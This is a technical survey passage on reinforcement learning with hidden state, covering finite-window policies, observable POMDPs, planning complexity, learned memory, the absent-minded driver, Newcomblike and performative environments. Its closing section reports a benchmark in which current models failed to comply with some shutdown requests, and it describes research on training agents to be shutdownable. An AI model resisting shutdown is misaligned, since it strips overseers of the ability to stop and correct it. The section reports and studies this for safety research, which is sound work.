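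Later work has mostly widened the conditions. *Refined Bounds on Near Optimality Finite Window Policies in POMDPs* (Demirci, Kara and Yüksel, 2024) covers continuous hidden states with a measure of disagreement that accounts for the distance between states. It also gives a separate condition under which the error shrinks geometrically for every sequence of observations. Such decay can usually be expected only on average, which is why Kara and Yüksel consider worst-case bounds like the one by Chandak and colleagues too restrictive for POMDPs. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) finds the same geometric decay when the agent must also keep some cost below a limit. The window then affects both which policies count as permissible and how much reward they earn.

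### The data a window needs

A longer window reduces the error but adds many more table entries to estimate. Jordan and Kamgarpour work out this trade-off for a simple method. The agent acts at random for one long run, counts how often each window follows each other window, and plans with the resulting table as if it described an MDP. What follows a window also depends on what came before it, so the counts mix different situations, but filter stability limits the resulting error.

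They assume that every hidden state can follow every other with probability at least p, and that every state produces every observation with probability at least w. With S hidden states, beliefs then forget at a rate f = Spw per step, and for rewards between −1 and 1 a window of m observations adds a loss of at most

4(1 − f)^(m−1) / (1 − γ)²

For a fixed window, the length of the run has to grow like 1/ε², where ε is the error in the estimated probabilities, which is the same rate as in an ordinary MDP. Earlier analyses gave 1/ε⁴, so halving the error now requires four times as much data instead of sixteen. The paper's model lets the reward depend only on the observation and the action, because a reward that depended on the hidden state could itself be evidence about that state. The paper states that the results extend to such rewards.

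Lengthening the window increases the required length of the run much more. Their test problem, *Probe*, has two hidden states that switch with probability 0.05 per step. The agent can probe, which reveals the state with probability 0.95, or guess the state for a reward of 1 or −1. Here p is 0.05 and w is 0.025, so each further step in the window multiplies the required length of the run by about (3/0.025)² = 14,400. The forgetting rate f is only 0.0025, so with γ = 0.9 the bound on the loss would be too loose to be useful for windows shorter than about 1,200 steps.

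In the simulations, windows of one to five steps were enough for steady improvement. The theory correctly predicts the direction of the effect but estimates its size poorly. The best policy with a short window probes once, acts on the answer while it stays in the window, and then probes again.

For some problems, no fixed window of history is long enough. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026), which applies windows to several agents learning at once, notes that without further assumptions the relevant information may lie arbitrarily far back. The coffee robot is an example if it earns a reward for delivering coffee that somebody requested at any earlier point, because the request may have come before the window starts, however long the window is.

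### Sensors that correct old beliefs

The overlap formula gives a worse result when sensors are better. A sensor that fully reveals the state has E = 0, which doubles α, even though the agent would then need only the latest observation. The formula accounts only for forgetting that comes from the environment's dynamics.

Evidence can also bring observers with different starting beliefs closer together. Suppose the hidden state never changes and a sensor identifies it correctly 75% of the time. One observer starts with a belief of 90% in the true state and another with 10%. Each correct reading multiplies the odds of the true state by 3, and each wrong one divides them by 3. After nine correct readings and three wrong ones, their beliefs are 99.98% and 98.8%, so they nearly agree even though α for this problem is 1.5.

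Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) build on this in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*. They call a POMDP *observable* if, for some constant g > 0, whenever two beliefs about the state differ by some amount, the distributions of observations they predict differ by at least g times as much. A sensor that shows the true state half of the time and a random state otherwise has g = 1/2. They make no assumption about the transitions, which helps in practice because a designer can often add a better sensor but can rarely change how the environment behaves.

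The condition can fail even when every pair of states has different observation probabilities. For example, one state might always show red, another always blue, and a third each colour half of the time. An agent that gives the first two states equal probability then expects exactly the same observations as one that is sure of the third. The condition also requires at least as many possible observations as states. The machine that runs hot fails it completely, with one observation for two temperatures. It still needs only one step of memory, because nothing older affects its temperature.

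In an observable POMDP, disagreement between beliefs shrinks exponentially fast on average, so a short window is nearly optimal. But the constants in the proof are enormous. Each step is only guaranteed to shrink the disagreement by a factor of 1 − g⁴/2⁴⁰, so for g = 1/2 the proof guarantees that it halves only after about 12 trillion steps. Like the other bounds, this one shows how the required memory grows with the problem but is too loose to use for choosing a window.

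### What planning costs

Even when an agent knows the exact model, finding a good policy is intractable in general. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that computing the best policy for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. According to *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026), the problem stays this hard even if each state always produces the same observation and the dynamics never change. Accepting a policy within a fixed error of the best does not remove the hardness either. When rewards are discounted and the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can always decide whether some policy reaches a given value.

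One shortcut is to plan on a grid of beliefs, with every probability rounded to a multiple of 0.1. Ten hidden states then give 92,378 possible beliefs, and twenty give about 20 million. Some POMDPs also have no nearly optimal policy with a reasonably short description, as Golowich and colleagues show under a standard assumption about complexity classes.

Restricted classes are easier. If the transitions are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, an agent with the model always knows the state and has nothing to infer. For observable POMDPs, Golowich and colleagues plan with short windows in time

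H(OA)^(C log(SH/ε)/g⁴)

for H steps, O observations, A actions and S states, where ε is the permitted loss and C is a constant. Such a running time is *quasi-polynomial*: the exponent grows, but only with the logarithm of the size of the problem.

Learning is harder than planning because the agent does not know the model. An algorithm by Liu and colleagues (2022) avoids needing exponentially many episodes by searching for the most rewarding model among those that fit the data well, but this search is intractable. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) replaces the search with a quasi-polynomial algorithm. Because the agent must explore hidden states without knowing which one it is in, it collects a small set of policies whose observation distributions can be combined, with moderate weights, to reproduce those of any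 other policy. Together, these policies reach every hidden state that the agent can reach.

#### Lower bounds that have lost their support

Golowich and colleagues also argued that quasi-polynomial time is close to the best possible for observable POMDPs, and that planning takes nearly exponential time if the only guarantee is that every two states look different. Both arguments assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the logic problem 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow (October 2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic (October 2026) published a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which uses a core algorithm that one of its models found. These lower bounds are therefore no longer supported. The refutations also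 remove the support for the claim that the learning algorithm's running time is optimal, and for the lower bounds in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (2024) on planning in latent MDPs whose contexts differ clearly.

Refuting the hypothesis does not by itself produce a faster planner. The reductions behind the lower bounds are still valid, so a polynomial-time planner for observable POMDPs would solve 3-SAT with n variables in time that grows like 2 to a multiple of √n. Without the hypothesis, the argument by Golowich and colleagues no longer rules out such a planner. The PSPACE and undecidability results do not rely on the hypothesis, and neither do lower bounds on the number of episodes, which measure data rather than computing time.

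### Smaller memories than a window

A window stores everything recent, relevant or not. A better memory keeps whatever helps to predict rewards, for as long as it helps.

Subramanian and colleagues (2022) made this precise with the *approximate information state*. It is any summary of the history that the agent can update step by step and that passes two tests. From the summary and the next action, one must be able to predict the expected reward to within some error ε, and the expected value of the next summary to within some error d. The policy that looks best according to the summary then loses at most

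2(ε + γd) / (1 − γ)

Neither test involves hidden states, so a network can train on both directly. Jordan and Kamgarpour note that a finite window is a special case.

For the machine that cools 90% of the time, the last action can serve as the summary. After a slow run, the mean reward for a fast run lies between 1.4 and 2, so a prediction of 1.7 is off by at most 0.3. The next summary is the next action, so d is 0. With γ = 0.9, the bound on the loss is 6, while the window formula gives 160 for the same memory. The first bound is tighter because it measures errors in reward instead of errors in belief.

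#### Reward machines

If the designers know which events matter, they can write the memory down. In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced the *reward machine*, a small table that reads events, changes its own internal state and gives out rewards. For the coffee robot, two internal states are enough:

| Internal state | Event | Reward | New internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| no open request | request | 0 | open request |
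| no open request | delivery | 0 | no open request |
| open request | delivery | 1 | no open request |

All other events leave the internal state unchanged. The robot's location and this one bit together form a Markovian state, no matter how long ago the request came. The bit plays the same role as the labels that Bacchus and colleagues derived from logical formulas, except that here the memory is specified directly.

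A learner that has the table can also learn more from each experience. When the robot delivers coffee without an open request, it earns nothing, but the learner can look up what the same delivery would have earned with a request open. It can therefore use one real delivery to update the Q-values for both internal states.

The robot has to be able to detect the events, though. If it is sometimes out of earshot when somebody asks for coffee, the internal state becomes a hidden fact, and the problem is a POMDP again.

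#### A clock as memory

Periodic policies need only a count of steps, not a record of events. On the machine, running fast on odd steps and slow on even steps earns 1 per step from a cool start, as much as a policy that stores the last action.

Learning such a policy is harder. The method of Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, whose row of coloured squares showed how much a schedule can gain, keeps a separate Q-table for each position in the cycle. Suppose an agent with two such tables explores by running the machine fast with probability 50% on every step. A fast run then averages −1 on both odd and even steps, and the agent learns never to run the machine fast. If it instead explores by running the machine fast with probability 90% on odd steps and 10% on even ones, a fast run averages +1.4 on odd steps and −3.4 on even ones, and the agent learns to alternate. Even with a clock, what the agent learns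 depends on the policy that collected the data, because the position in the cycle indicates the temperature only if the agent follows a schedule.

### What trained networks remember

In larger problems, a neural network has to learn what to remember. A *recurrent network* carries a fixed-size internal state from step to step. A *transformer* keeps a long window of past inputs and can look up any part of it. A *state-space model* is a recurrent network whose internal state changes by a linear rule, which speeds up training on long sequences.

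In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculated the smallest memory a task requires and checked whether recurrent networks acquire it. In one task, a robot arm sees two cues, one for where to grasp an object and one for where to put it down, and then waits. Its behaviour while waiting depends on neither cue, but it needs 2 bits of memory until the grasp, 1 bit until the object is in place and none afterwards. The robot would not need to remember the second cue during the wait if that cue were going to reappear before it was needed.

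An agent can need to remember much less than the full belief state. In another task, an early test reveals which of up to 512 masses an object has, but the mass never affects what the expert does. With 512 masses, networks that learned to imitate the expert carried only 0.03 bits of information about the mass while grasping. These networks succeeded in 91–99% of trials across all numbers of masses. Networks that also had to identify the mass carried up to 8.7 bits.

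Training often failed to produce even a small memory. On two standard memory tests, 87 of 192 training runs produced a network that remembered what it needed and succeeded at least 99% of the time. All 32 runs failed when the network had to hold two or three bits for 100 steps, although a table with four or eight rows would have been enough. Li and colleagues got better results by also training the network to predict the expert's future behaviour. In the hardest version of the robot task that used camera images, this raised the number of networks with sufficient memory from none to six out of eight, and the average success rate from 8% to 57%.

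These networks had an expert to copy, but an agent that learns from rewards must also discover that remembering something increases its reward. A good architecture solves only part of that problem. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023), Ni and colleagues found that transformers could learn tasks that depend on an observation from 1,500 steps earlier, but did not make agents better at working out which distant action had led to a reward. *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports that a state-space model beat ordinary recurrent networks on a simple memory task and ran faster than transformers on long sequences. Even when a network has access to past information, it may not use it. In Gözel's experiments, the PPO networks that received 32 past values hardly benefited from them until λ was high enough.

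### Facts that leave no trace

Memory can recover only the information in the agent's history of actions and rewards. Suppose a fast run heats the machine only half of the time, at random, while a slow run always cools it. An agent that remembers its last action faces an MDP again, with the hidden temperature reduced to noise in the reward. A fast run after a slow one earns 2, and a fast run after a fast one earns 2 or −4 with equal probability, for a mean of −1. These averages no longer depend on the policy. The agent's best policy is to alternate, which earns an average of 1 per step. An agent with a thermometer would run the machine fast whenever it is cool and average 4/3 per step. More memory would not let the first agent match this, because its history doesn't show whether the latest fast run heated the machine. The reward for the next fast run does reveal it, but that run also sets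 a new temperature.

A permanent fact can be just as inaccessible. If a single coin toss decides whether action A or action B earns 1 from then on, and the other earns 0, an agent can identify the better action by seeing one reward. An agent that never sees its rewards earns an expected 1/2 per step, however long its record gets.

Some hidden structure cannot be recovered from any record of actions and observations. In *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026) try to reconstruct a POMDP from a long sequence of random actions and the resulting observations. In one of their test problems, the agent drifts along a row of positions, most of which give the same observations whatever action it takes. Their method recovers how the agent moves between groups of look-alike states, but not within a group. To prove that no method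 could do better from such data, they construct two POMDPs that differ in how the agent moves among the look-alike states. Under any sequence of actions, each sequence of observations is still as likely in one POMDP as in the other.

If the observations include the rewards, this ambiguity doesn't hurt the agent's performance, since every policy has the same expected return in both POMDPs. It matters when somebody later attaches a reward to one of the look-alike states. The two POMDPs may then have different optimal policies, and the agent cannot tell from the old data which one it is in.

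## What if the environment responds to the policy itself?

In a POMDP, the policy influences rewards only through the actions the agent takes. The machine that runs hot heats up after a fast run, whether the agent chose that run with certainty or by tossing a coin. Other environments respond to the policy's action probabilities, because people or other systems know the policy or can predict it. If drivers know that a self-driving car always gives way, they may pull out in front of it before it has done anything.

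Both kinds of environment can produce the same averages, yet an algorithm that works in one may fail in the other. A puzzle from game theory is a borderline case, because it involves no predictor but the agent's belief about where it is depends on its own policy.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver who has to leave the highway at the second of two junctions to get home. Getting home is worth 4. Leaving at the first junction leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The junctions look the same, and the driver can't remember whether he has already passed one. The problem therefore has two hidden states that produce the same observation, and the driver's policy is memoryless.

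If he drives on with probability p at each junction, his expected payoff is

p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p²

This peaks at 4/3 when p = 2/3. Always driving on is worth 1, always leaving is worth 0, and tossing a coin at each junction is worth 1.25. Randomness helps because the driver can meet the same observation twice on one trip, which Piccione and Rubinstein call absent-mindedness. They show that without absent-mindedness, some deterministic strategy always does at least as well as any random one.

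A driver who follows the best plan reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so the first accounts for 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 of all the junctions he meets. If he drives on with probability p, the share is 1/(1 + p), which is the first junction's undiscounted occupancy weight. The share is 1/2 if he always drives on.

Now he reconsiders his plan. He holds the 3/5 fixed and looks for the best probability of driving on, at this junction and at any later one:

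(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p)

The maximum is at p = 1/3. He knew he would reach a junction, and his preferences haven't changed, but he now wants to drive on half as often as he had planned. The only plan he would keep after reconsidering in this way is to drive on with probability 4/9, which has an average payoff of 1.19 instead of 1.33.

### Which beliefs, and which choice?

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry argue that there is no inconsistency, because a driver at one junction decides only what he does there and should take his behaviour at the other junction as given. Leaving is then worth (2/5) × 4 = 1.6. Driving on is worth 2 at the first junction, since he will leave at the next one with probability 1/3, and 1 at the second. The average is (3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1 = 1.6, the same as for leaving, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. The earlier calculation changed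 his behaviour at both junctions but kept the same belief about which junction he is at, even though that belief depends on his behaviour at the first.

In this comparison, the advantage of driving on is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p) for any p. The numerator is the slope of 4p − 3p², so the driver is in effect computing the policy gradient divided by the average number of junctions per trip. Piccione and Rubinstein prove more generally that an optimal strategy always passes this one-action test if the beliefs match long-run frequencies. A policy-gradient learner that uses full returns can therefore find the best plan. Q-learning, which bootstraps from the shared observation, values the two actions equally only at p = 1/3, where the driver averages a payoff of 1.

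The result depends on the driver's beliefs. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a rule that splits each trip's original probability equally among the junctions on that trip. Under the best plan, this rule gives the first junction a probability of 2/3 instead of 3/5. Driving on then has an expected payoff of 5/3, compared with 4/3 for leaving, so the plan fails the test.

The same rule also exposes the driver to losing bets. Suppose a coin decides whether he will pass one junction or two, and he always drives on. Under the rule, he assigns the one-junction trip a probability of 1/2 at every junction, so he will accept a bet that wins 1.10 on that trip and loses 1 otherwise. He accepts it twice on the longer trip, so he wins 1.10 on half his trips and loses 2 on the other half. With frequency beliefs, he would assign the one-junction trip a probability of 1/3 and refuse the bet.

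Frequency beliefs also have an odd feature. Before the trip, the driver assigns a probability of 1/3 to leaving too early. At a junction, this drops to (3/5) × (1/3) = 1/5, even though he was already certain that he would reach one. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) accept this and point out that absent-mindedness can change probabilities without any new information.

In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997), Gilboa attributes the paradox to the model and argues that no two decisions on the same path should share an information set. He replaces the driver with two agents, each equally likely to act first. If both follow the same rule, the equilibrium is again to drive on with probability 2/3. In their survey of the replies, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein object that Gilboa's game has another equilibrium, in which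 one agent leaves and the other drives on. Its expected payoff is 2, which a single driver can't achieve. They also report an approach that Lipman described, in which the driver expects to repeat whatever he decides now. The solution is then again to leave with probability 5/9.

Piccione and Rubinstein conclude that the standard model does not specify whether a change of mind carries over to the next junction, and they leave the dispute open. Board later found in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* that the best plan can fail even the one-action test if the driver's information has a less regular structure. Nobody disputes that p = 2/3 gives the highest average payoff over many trips, which is the usual way to judge a memoryless policy.

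### Newcomblike decision processes

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that respond to the policy directly. A *Newcomblike decision process* is an MDP except that the transition and reward functions also depend on the policy π. The next state is drawn from T(s, a, π), and the reward from R(s, a, s′, π). The same action in the same state can therefore have different results depending on how likely the agent was to choose it.

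Their motivating example is the careful self-driving car. Suppose a company randomly chooses days on which its cars drive carefully or aggressively, and tells no one. Other drivers behave the same on both kinds of day, and the experiment may well favour careful driving. Once the company deploys careful cars everywhere, other drivers learn that they can cut them off, so journeys take longer and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment correctly measured the effect of a careful action under a mixed policy, which differs from the effect of always driving carefully.

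The name comes from Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has put the million in the opaque box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. In *Death in Damascus*, the agent chooses between two cities, and Death waits in the one where he expects to find the agent. Bell and colleagues give both problems a single state and these rewards:

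| Action | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| take one box | 10 | 0 |
| take both boxes | 15 | 5 |

| Action | Death expects Damascus | Death expects Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| go to Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| go to Aleppo | 10 | 0 |

The prediction is random, with the same probabilities as the policy but independent of the action actually taken. If the agent takes one box with probability p, that action earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 5 + 10p. Taking both is better by 5 for every p. But the policy as a whole earns

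p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

so the best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10 instead of 5.

In Death in Damascus, an agent that goes to Damascus with probability d earns 20d(1 − d) on average. The best policy is to flip a fair coin, which earns 5, while either deterministic policy earns 0. The problem with two look-alike states from Singh and colleagues has the same averages when R = 5 and 5 is added to every reward, so a memoryless agent could not tell the two problems apart by average reward. An agent that alternates between its two actions could, because alternating earns 10 per step with look-alike states and 0 against a predictor who knows the schedule.

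### Why value learners end up at ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues call a policy *strongly ratifiable* if every action it takes has the highest Q-value, given that the agent follows this policy. They prove that if a value learner becomes greedy over time, and its Q-values become accurate whenever its policy settles, then it can converge only to a strongly ratifiable policy. When the policy settles, the environment's response to it settles too, so the Q-values approach the true ones for that policy. The learner would then stop taking any action that was worse than another. Q-learning and Sarsa meet the accuracy condition if the environment responds continuously to the policy, the step sizes are suitable and the agent keeps exploring.

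In Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so a value learner that converges will earn 5 instead of 10. Looking further ahead doesn't help, because the loss from taking both boxes never appears in a later reward. In contrast, the absent-minded driver's best plan and the best memoryless policy for the machine both pass the one-action test once it includes all later rewards.

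A ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment's response to the policy is continuous, but there may be several, and some may earn much less than others. Suppose an agent plays a game with a copy of itself in which both earn 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Always choosing A, always choosing B, and choosing A with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable, but the last earns only 2/3 on average.

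The result is weaker for agents that stop exploring. The actions they keep taking must still be equally good, but an action they have stopped taking may be better. If an agent stops taking both boxes early enough, it can keep taking one box and earn 10, by luck rather than by learning about the predictor.

### Learners that never settle

An ε-greedy agent that keeps exploring can't converge in Death in Damascus, because the only ratifiable policy is to choose the city by a fair coin flip, and the agent always favours one city. Even if it spends half its time in each city over the long run, it earns almost no reward, since Death knows which city it favours at any given moment.

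Softmax agents can randomise evenly, and in practice this often helps. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version of Death in Damascus in which an agent that meets Death in Aleppo still earns 5. The best policy, also the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. The researchers lowered the temperature as n^(−α), where n is the number of steps, and ran 20,000 simulations of 5,000 steps for each of many values of α. The agents reliably found the best policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

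The *Repellor Problem* defeats even slow cooling. It has three actions in a cycle, and the expected reward for action i is

π(aᵢ₊₁) + 4 × 13³ × π(aᵢ) × Πⱼ (π(aⱼ) − 1/4)

The second term applies only if all three probabilities are at least 1/4. The only ratifiable policy is to choose all actions equally often. Near that policy, the second term is about five times the action's own probability, so making an action slightly more likely also raises its reward, and the policy moves away. Further out, the second term vanishes and the reward for each action is the probability of the next one in the cycle, so the action the agent favours keeps changing around the cycle. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax agent whose temperature falls to zero almost surely never converges here, provided it explores forever and uses the same learning rate for all actions. In their plot of the expected policy changes,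 the arrows point away from the centre.

Simulations suggest that the same effect occurs in a simpler game that looks less contrived than the formula. The agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same action probabilities, and earns 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. In five runs with a softmax agent, the probability of rock kept oscillating. It also oscillated in five runs with an ε-greedy agent, with longer and longer periods. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither agent converges but have no proof. Convergence would not be desirable here anyway, because the ratifiable policy plays all three moves equally often and averages −3, whereas always playing rock draws every time and earns 0.

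### Retraining against a moving environment

Many deployed systems learn in rounds rather than continuously. Their operators collect data under one policy, train a new policy on it, deploy that, and repeat. *Performative Prediction* (2020) analysed such retraining for predictive models that change the data they will later be trained on. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extended the idea to MDPs. Deploying a policy π produces an MDP M(π), with its own rewards and transition probabilities. A policy is *performatively stable* if it is optimal in the MDP it produces, and *performatively optimal* if it earns at least as much in its own MDP as any other policy would earn in its own. A policy that is strongly ratifiable in every state is also performatively stable.

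Their example has one state and two actions. If the agent takes action A with probability θ, A earns 1/2 − εθ and B earns 1/2 + εθ. For any θ above 0, B looks better, so retraining leads to the stable policy of always taking B, which earns 1/2. But the average reward, 1/2 + εθ(1 − 2θ), is highest at θ = 1/4. Retraining misses this because it treats the reward for B as fixed, when taking A some of the time raises it.

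Retraining may also fail to converge. Mandal and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the objective, (λ/2) times the sum of the squared discounted visits to each combination of state and action. This favours policies that spread their visits evenly and makes each new policy respond less sharply to the data. They also assume that rewards and transitions change smoothly: moving the visit frequencies by some amount changes them by at most ε_r and ε_p times as much. With S states, retraining then converges if

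λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

With ten states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.001, λ has to exceed about 200,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, their discounted sum is at most 10, so a penalty that large leaves the rewards almost no influence on the policy. A high softmax temperature had a similar effect on the machine. Retraining converged, but to a policy that loses reward.

Mandal and colleagues tested retraining on a grid where one agent steers and a group of others can override it by majority vote, though overriding carries a penalty. The others respond to the first agent's policy through a softmax rule. With λ = 1, retraining failed to converge when their response was very sharp. With a gentler response, it converged only if λ was large enough, and larger values made it converge faster. When the learner had to estimate the new environment from sampled runs, it ended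 up near the stable policy, and more samples brought it closer. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the convergence result to problems with too many states to list in a table.

#### Without smoothness

Smoothness is hard to check, and it fails if other agents switch abruptly to a new best response. There may then be no stable policy. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, lets the learner draw one of several policies at the start of each episode, and the environment responds to the policy drawn. An online algorithm can then reach *local* stability however abruptly the environment responds, with a remaining shortfall that shrinks like 1/√T over T rounds.

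Local stability weights each possible improvement by how often the deployed policies visit the state where it occurs. An improvement in a state they rarely reach therefore counts for little, even if a different policy would go there often. Global stability compares the deployed policies with complete alternative policies. Mandal constructs a chain of states in which local stability is achievable but every mixture of policies falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount.

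Stability is hard to reach because transitions change with the policy. If transition probabilities can vary only within a range ε_P, an algorithm can get within roughly γε_P/(1 − γ)³ of global stability, however the rewards depend on the policy. With data from sampled runs, no algorithm can guarantee better than roughly γε_P/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9, these bounds are 900 and 9 times ε_P. A stable policy need not be optimal, however. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the only stable mixture of the two choices is to take both boxes every time.

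### Learning the optimal policy instead

For a POMDP, the policy gradient is easy to estimate because the environment's probabilities do not contain the policy's parameters θ. Here they do, so two further terms appear:

∇J = E[G Σₜ (∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) + ∇log P_θ(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)) + Σₜ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ, aₜ)]

The term with P_θ measures how changing the policy shifts the transitions, and the last term measures how it shifts the rewards. In Newcomb's problem, the ordinary term is 10p − (5 + 10p) = −5, which pushes the agent towards taking both boxes. The reward term is +10, because raising p raises the expected reward of each action by ten times the increase in p. The sum is +5, which is the slope of 5 + 5p.

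*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) builds an algorithm on this formula, which earned considerably more reward in experiments than methods that seek stability. The agent needs a model of how rewards and transitions depend on the policy, because a record of actions and rewards under one policy doesn't contain that information. The theoretical guarantee is loose, since it allows an error of about 1/(1 − γ), the same order as the largest possible return when rewards are at most 1.

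Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, compare the returns of slightly different policies, so they don't need a model. In Newcomb's problem, deploying p = 0.5 and then p = 0.6 would give average rewards of 7.5 and 8, which implies a slope of 5. Their objective includes a bonus for randomness. They prove that their algorithm reaches the performatively optimal policy for this objective in polynomial time if the environment responds smoothly, every state is visited often enough, and the bonus outweighs the environment's sensitivity to the policy. The environment must also respond to each test policy, so the method would not work for a car company whose trial runs nobody else knows about.

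#### Infra-Bayesian agents

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) address this more directly by having the agent evaluate whole policies. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decisions for agents whose models may all be wrong. When such an agent has no basis for assigning probabilities to its hypotheses, it chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward.

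In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains 1 and the opaque box 10 or nothing. A predictor with accuracy α reads the policy and expects one box with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α. The expected reward is then

10[p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p)

whose slope in p is 20α − 11. Taking one box is best if α is above 0.55, and taking both is best below that. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose correctly on both sides of the threshold. Aryal and colleagues report that it also found the best policies in Death in Damascus and the coordination game.

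The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, however, so it had nothing to learn and picked the best policy from a list of candidates. With only one hypothesis, its worst case was also its average case, and any planner that scores policies instead of actions would have done equally well. The worst-case rule mattered in a different experiment, where the better of two arms might carry a risk of losing 1,000. When almost all worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that wrongly expected safety had a catastrophe rate of 65%, against 4% for both the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent with the right prior. When almost all worlds were safe, caution raised the median regret from 0.4 to 39.6.

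### When hidden variables are enough

Some problems that involve a predictor are ordinary MDPs. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor predicts the action itself with fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. The prediction is then a hidden fact whose probabilities depend only on the current action, so averaging over it is harmless. With 90% accuracy and their payoffs, taking one box earns 9 on average and taking both earns 6, so Q-learning learns to take one box.

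If people respond to what they have seen the agent do, their expectations are a hidden fact that depends on its actions, and the problem is a POMDP. Drivers who learn from encounters with careful cars are an example. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024), the environment at each round depends on its previous condition and the deployed policy, so that condition could include people's expectations. Basu and colleagues give the example of a bank whose approval rate gradually shifts the average credit score of future applicants. Their formula uses the probability of approval, but if the loans actually granted cause the shift, the average score can serve as a hidden state. With many applicants, using the approval probability gives nearly the same predictions as using the loans granted.

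The case is less obvious if the predictor runs a copy of the agent once and fills the opaque box only if the copy takes one box. We can model this as two steps with the same observation, one in the simulation and one in reality. An agent that can't tell them apart is in the position of the absent-minded driver. Taking one box in the simulation adds 10 to the later reward, and taking one box in reality gives up 5. If the agent is equally likely to be in either, taking one box is better by (10 − 5)/2 = 2.5. A policy-gradient learner with full returns would therefore learn to take one box if its training data include the simulated steps, but both boxes if the data contain only the real ones.

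A predictor that simulates several choices fits the same scheme with more steps. But over any fixed number of choices, a memoryless policy's expected reward changes continuously with its probabilities. The scheme therefore cannot represent a predictor that leaves the box empty if the probability of taking one box is even slightly below 1, because that makes the expected reward jump.

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) give a sharper criterion in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*. They construct two agents that behave identically in every situation that can arise. Both always take action A, but one would take B if it had ever taken B before. The environment simulates a history in which the agent has taken B, then gives a reward of 1 to the agent that would return to A and 0 to the other. In a POMDP the two would receive the same reward because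 they take the same actions, so no hidden variable that responds only to real actions can explain the difference.

In another of their environments, each room contains a button with probability 25%. Pushing it earns 1, and not pushing it loses 1. In a room without a button, the action has no effect, and the agent earns 1 if it would not have pushed a button and loses 1 if it would have. An agent averages −0.5 per step if it always pushes and +0.5 if it never does. Over 100,000 steps, Q-learning averaged −0.45, DQN −0.47 and PPO −0.24. When there is a button, pushing it earns 2 more than not pushing, while in rooms without one the reward depends on the agent's policy and not on the action it takes there.

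## Can a reward on hidden facts be used on purpose?

A designer can also hide a fact deliberately, so that the best policy is a random one. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) does this with the *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories*, or DReST. The agent repeats a short task many times and can influence how long each run lasts. It earns less for a length it has chosen often before, but it cannot see its earlier choices. The hidden fact is the record of those choices, so it depends almost entirely on the agent's own actions.

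The purpose is to make agents that do not resist being switched off. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven current models in *ShutdownMod*, and none complied with every shutdown request. The worst failed to comply with 11.7% of requests on a set of command-line tasks. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. "Preference" here describes behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Training an agent to choose between lengths at random is therefore the same as training it to have no preference about length.

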